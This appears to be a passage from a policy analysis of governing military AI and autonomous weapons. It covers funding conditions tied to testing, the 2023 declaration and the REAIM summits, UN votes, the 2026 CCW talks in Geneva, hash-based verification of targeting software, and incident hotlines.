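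A legislature can discourage programme managers from rushing by making some of their funding depend on testing. For example, it could approve $200 million for a targeting system but withhold a quarter until an independent office confirms that the planned trials are complete. Skipping trials would then delay $50 million, whatever a rival state was doing. The manager of the Osprey programme had the opposite incentive, and put a funding deadline ahead of tests. The condition should specify the trials, because a manager who only has to pass "a test" by September may choose an easy one.

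Lawmakers can also demand regular reports on how many trials a programme planned and completed, how often officials waived a rule, and how many proposed targets turned out to be wrong. An official who would have to explain 70 missing tests has a reason to run them. Some of the figures would be secret, but the relevant committees could still see them.

Legislators face the same pressure as armies. In Germany, parliament's budget committee must approve military contracts above €25 million. In December 2020, the Social Democrats stopped a plan to arm the country's leased Heron TP drones by withholding their support. Parliament's committees approved missiles for the drones in April 2022, after Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. People would have controlled these drones remotely, so the case is about whether to buy weapons, not how thoroughly to test them.

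Both chambers of the US Congress have drafted rules on autonomous weapons for the 2027 defence bill. Nguyen also wants Congress to fund independent evaluation and put the revised Directive 3000.09 into law. Horowitz warns of growing concern that parts of the Trump administration might not feel bound by rules Congress sets. Withholding money may therefore work better than a general requirement to test.

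### Declarations and summits

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it agree to test military AI rigorously within well-defined uses, have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this was already American policy, so the declaration required little new of the United States, though it might have done more in countries without such rules.

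The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits the same year, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

| Measure | Who supported it | Who opposed it or stayed out | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia | No |
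| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 states by late 2024, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan | China and Russia | No |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China | No |
| US-Chinese statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | United States and China | Other nuclear powers were not involved | No |
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 states | Six against, including the United States and Russia; China abstained | No |
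| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | United States and China | No |
| Geneva decision on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Adopted by consensus | No state blocked the final wording | No; it leaves the legal form of any later agreement open |

Support for the summit texts fell from more than 60 states to 35 within three years. The United States and China endorsed the first text but declined to endorse the third. The texts differed, so the counts are only a rough measure of how willing states were to accept limits.

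Like Directive 3000.09, the US-led declaration and the first two summit texts set no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials, so a government could endorse all three and still test less. Endorsement may help officials who already want more testing, because they can cite their government's promise, but the texts set no penalty for overruling those officials.

### What the UN votes reveal

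The United Nations General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against, according to the United Nations. A year later the vote was 164 to 6. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (United Nations, 2025) lists the additional opponents as Burundi, Israel and the United States, which has the world's largest military budget.

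Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) notes that the 2025 resolution mentions the risk of "an emerging arms race". The campaign group was disappointed that the resolution did not start negotiations on a treaty. The resolution only urged states to finish preparing the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". The figure of 156 comes from an earlier committee vote on the same text. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that support rose to 163 states in the equivalent committee vote of 2026.

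These resolutions are not binding, so governments risk little by voting for them. Still, the votes suggest that most governments want some international rules, while the United States and Russia, which have more to lose from limits on such weapons, do not want the Assembly's version.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for prudence in developing military AI. Their statement set up no inspections and did not define human control.

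The two rivals could agree on this partly because neither had much to gain by letting software launch a nuclear weapon. A country with submarines that can survive an attack does not have to retaliate within minutes. But in conventional targeting, saving a few minutes can determine whether a mobile launcher escapes. Agreement on nuclear launches is therefore weak evidence that the same states would accept limits on conventional targeting software.

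A broader nuclear resolution was more divisive. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among those that voted against, but not China. The resolution covered far more than the decision to launch, and could apply to an early-warning computer that sorts radar signals. A government could therefore have opposed it and still meant to keep people in charge of launching.

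### The talks in Geneva

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). An agreed definition could prevent some confusion over what counts as an autonomous weapon. But *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the expert group's report as heavily watered down. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

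The CCW's review conference followed on 16–21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

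Løvold describes how the proposal grew weaker over the last two days. Delegates first discussed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term few in the room seemed to understand, and it later became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still committed states to "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, the text committed states only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

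An expert group will work on this in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether the result should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy". UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

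States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, says in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that they are increasingly prepared to do so if the CCW remains blocked. He compares this to the Oslo Process, which produced a treaty banning cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could limit what its members bought or built but would do little to reassure an army facing a rival that had stayed out.

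Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires the protocol's members to determine, before they use a new weapon, whether its use would break international law. The United States has not ratified the protocol but carries out legal reviews under its own policy. Article 36 does not require members to publish their reviews, so a rival cannot tell how thorough they were.

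### Why compliance is hard to check

Arms control treaties work best when they limit things that inspectors can count. New START, a nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year each. A missile takes months to build and needs a silo, a submarine or a large vehicle. Targeting software is harder to limit this way because an army can copy it to a thousand drones in an afternoon without any change visible in satellite images.

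Inspecting the weapon also does not settle whether a human controls it, since the same drone may be able to run in a supervised or an autonomous mode. An update could remove the operator's approval step the day after an inspector sees it used.

Reading the code would reveal more, but few armies would let a rival read theirs, because the rival might learn how to fool the software. Cryptography offers a partial solution. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and even a small change to the file produces a different string. A state could register the string for an approved version of its software and let inspectors compare it with the strings for the software on randomly chosen drones.

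If one drone in ten carried a different version of the software, checking 30 drones would find at least one mismatch about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). But the inspectors would have to trust the device that calculated the string, and the army could install other software after they left. A matching string also does not show that the registered version performed well in trials. This kind of check is more useful after an incident, when investigators have a particular weapon and its records, than as a guarantee of what an army will do in a war.

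### Measures that need less trust

Some proposals, such as shared test standards, do not require either side to reveal its software. The standards could define what counts as an independent trial, how to report false alarms and which changes require new tests. Allies could then accept one another's results and save time, so each would have less reason to skip tests. Rivals could use the same standards without exchanging data, though neither would know whether the other had followed them. Governments are also reluctant to share better test methods, because the methods would help a rival build better weapons.

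A hotline deals with what happens after a failure. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an autonomous weapon on a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If its owner can quickly explain that the weapon malfunctioned, the other side may hold back. Horowitz and Scharre have proposed an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on one the American and Soviet navies reached in 1972 to avoid collisions and dangerous manoeuvres at sea. The 1972 agreement regulated behaviour both crews could observe, so it did not depend on counting ships.

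A state could claim that a deliberate attack was a malfunction. It might also refuse to talk, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when he declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

Hotlines could even weaken the incentive to test, because they make failures less harmful. In the game between two armies, suppose a hotline reduced the harm from every failure by a quarter. An army would then do better to rush if it thought its rival was more than 12.5 per cent likely to rush, compared with 50 per cent without the hotline. If both armies still tested, they would be better off with the hotline than without it. This is a reason to combine hotlines with testing rules, since a misunderstanding between nuclear powers could do far more harm than anything in the game.

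Publishing review procedures is the easiest measure to start, and the United States and Britain already do it. Their documents show which checks a weapon should pass, but outsiders cannot see how often officials carry them out. Governments could also publish yearly totals of reviews, waivers, and planned and completed trials.

A rival still has to believe the totals. In the game, even an army that intends to rush is better off if its rival tests (−10 against −20), so careful and reckless armies both have reason to claim to be careful. Figures are more credible when an independent auditor can contradict them, as GAO can in the United States. China has no comparable body that publishes critical audits of its army's weapon tests. It could invite foreign observers to some trials, which would be harder to fake than a statement, but it might show them only its best systems.

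### Does restraint favour whoever cheats?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that governments may resist regulating their own military AI for fear of losing an advantage. If two armies promise to wait and one secretly breaks the promise, the other may enter a war with older equipment. This fear is more reasonable for AI than for missiles because software is harder to check.

The treaty banning anti-personnel mines shows how fear of a rival can undo restraint. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had observed it for years, but in 2025 they gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. Russia had never joined the treaty, so it was not cheating, but its neighbours now saw a greater danger and no longer wanted to give up a weapon that Russia kept.

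The reply is that testing a weapon, unlike banning mines, doesn't require a state to give it up. A state that completes its trials gets a targeting system that is more likely to hit what its officers intended. During the trials, it can keep the previous version in service and prepare a limited emergency release in case war breaks out.

This reply is strongest for software that an army will use for years, and weaker for a drone part that the enemy will soon learn to jam. It also fails if the advantage of fielding a system first outweighs the harm an army expects from its own failures. Such an army would need to face a credible penalty for rushing, and neither the 2023 declaration nor the Geneva decision provides one.
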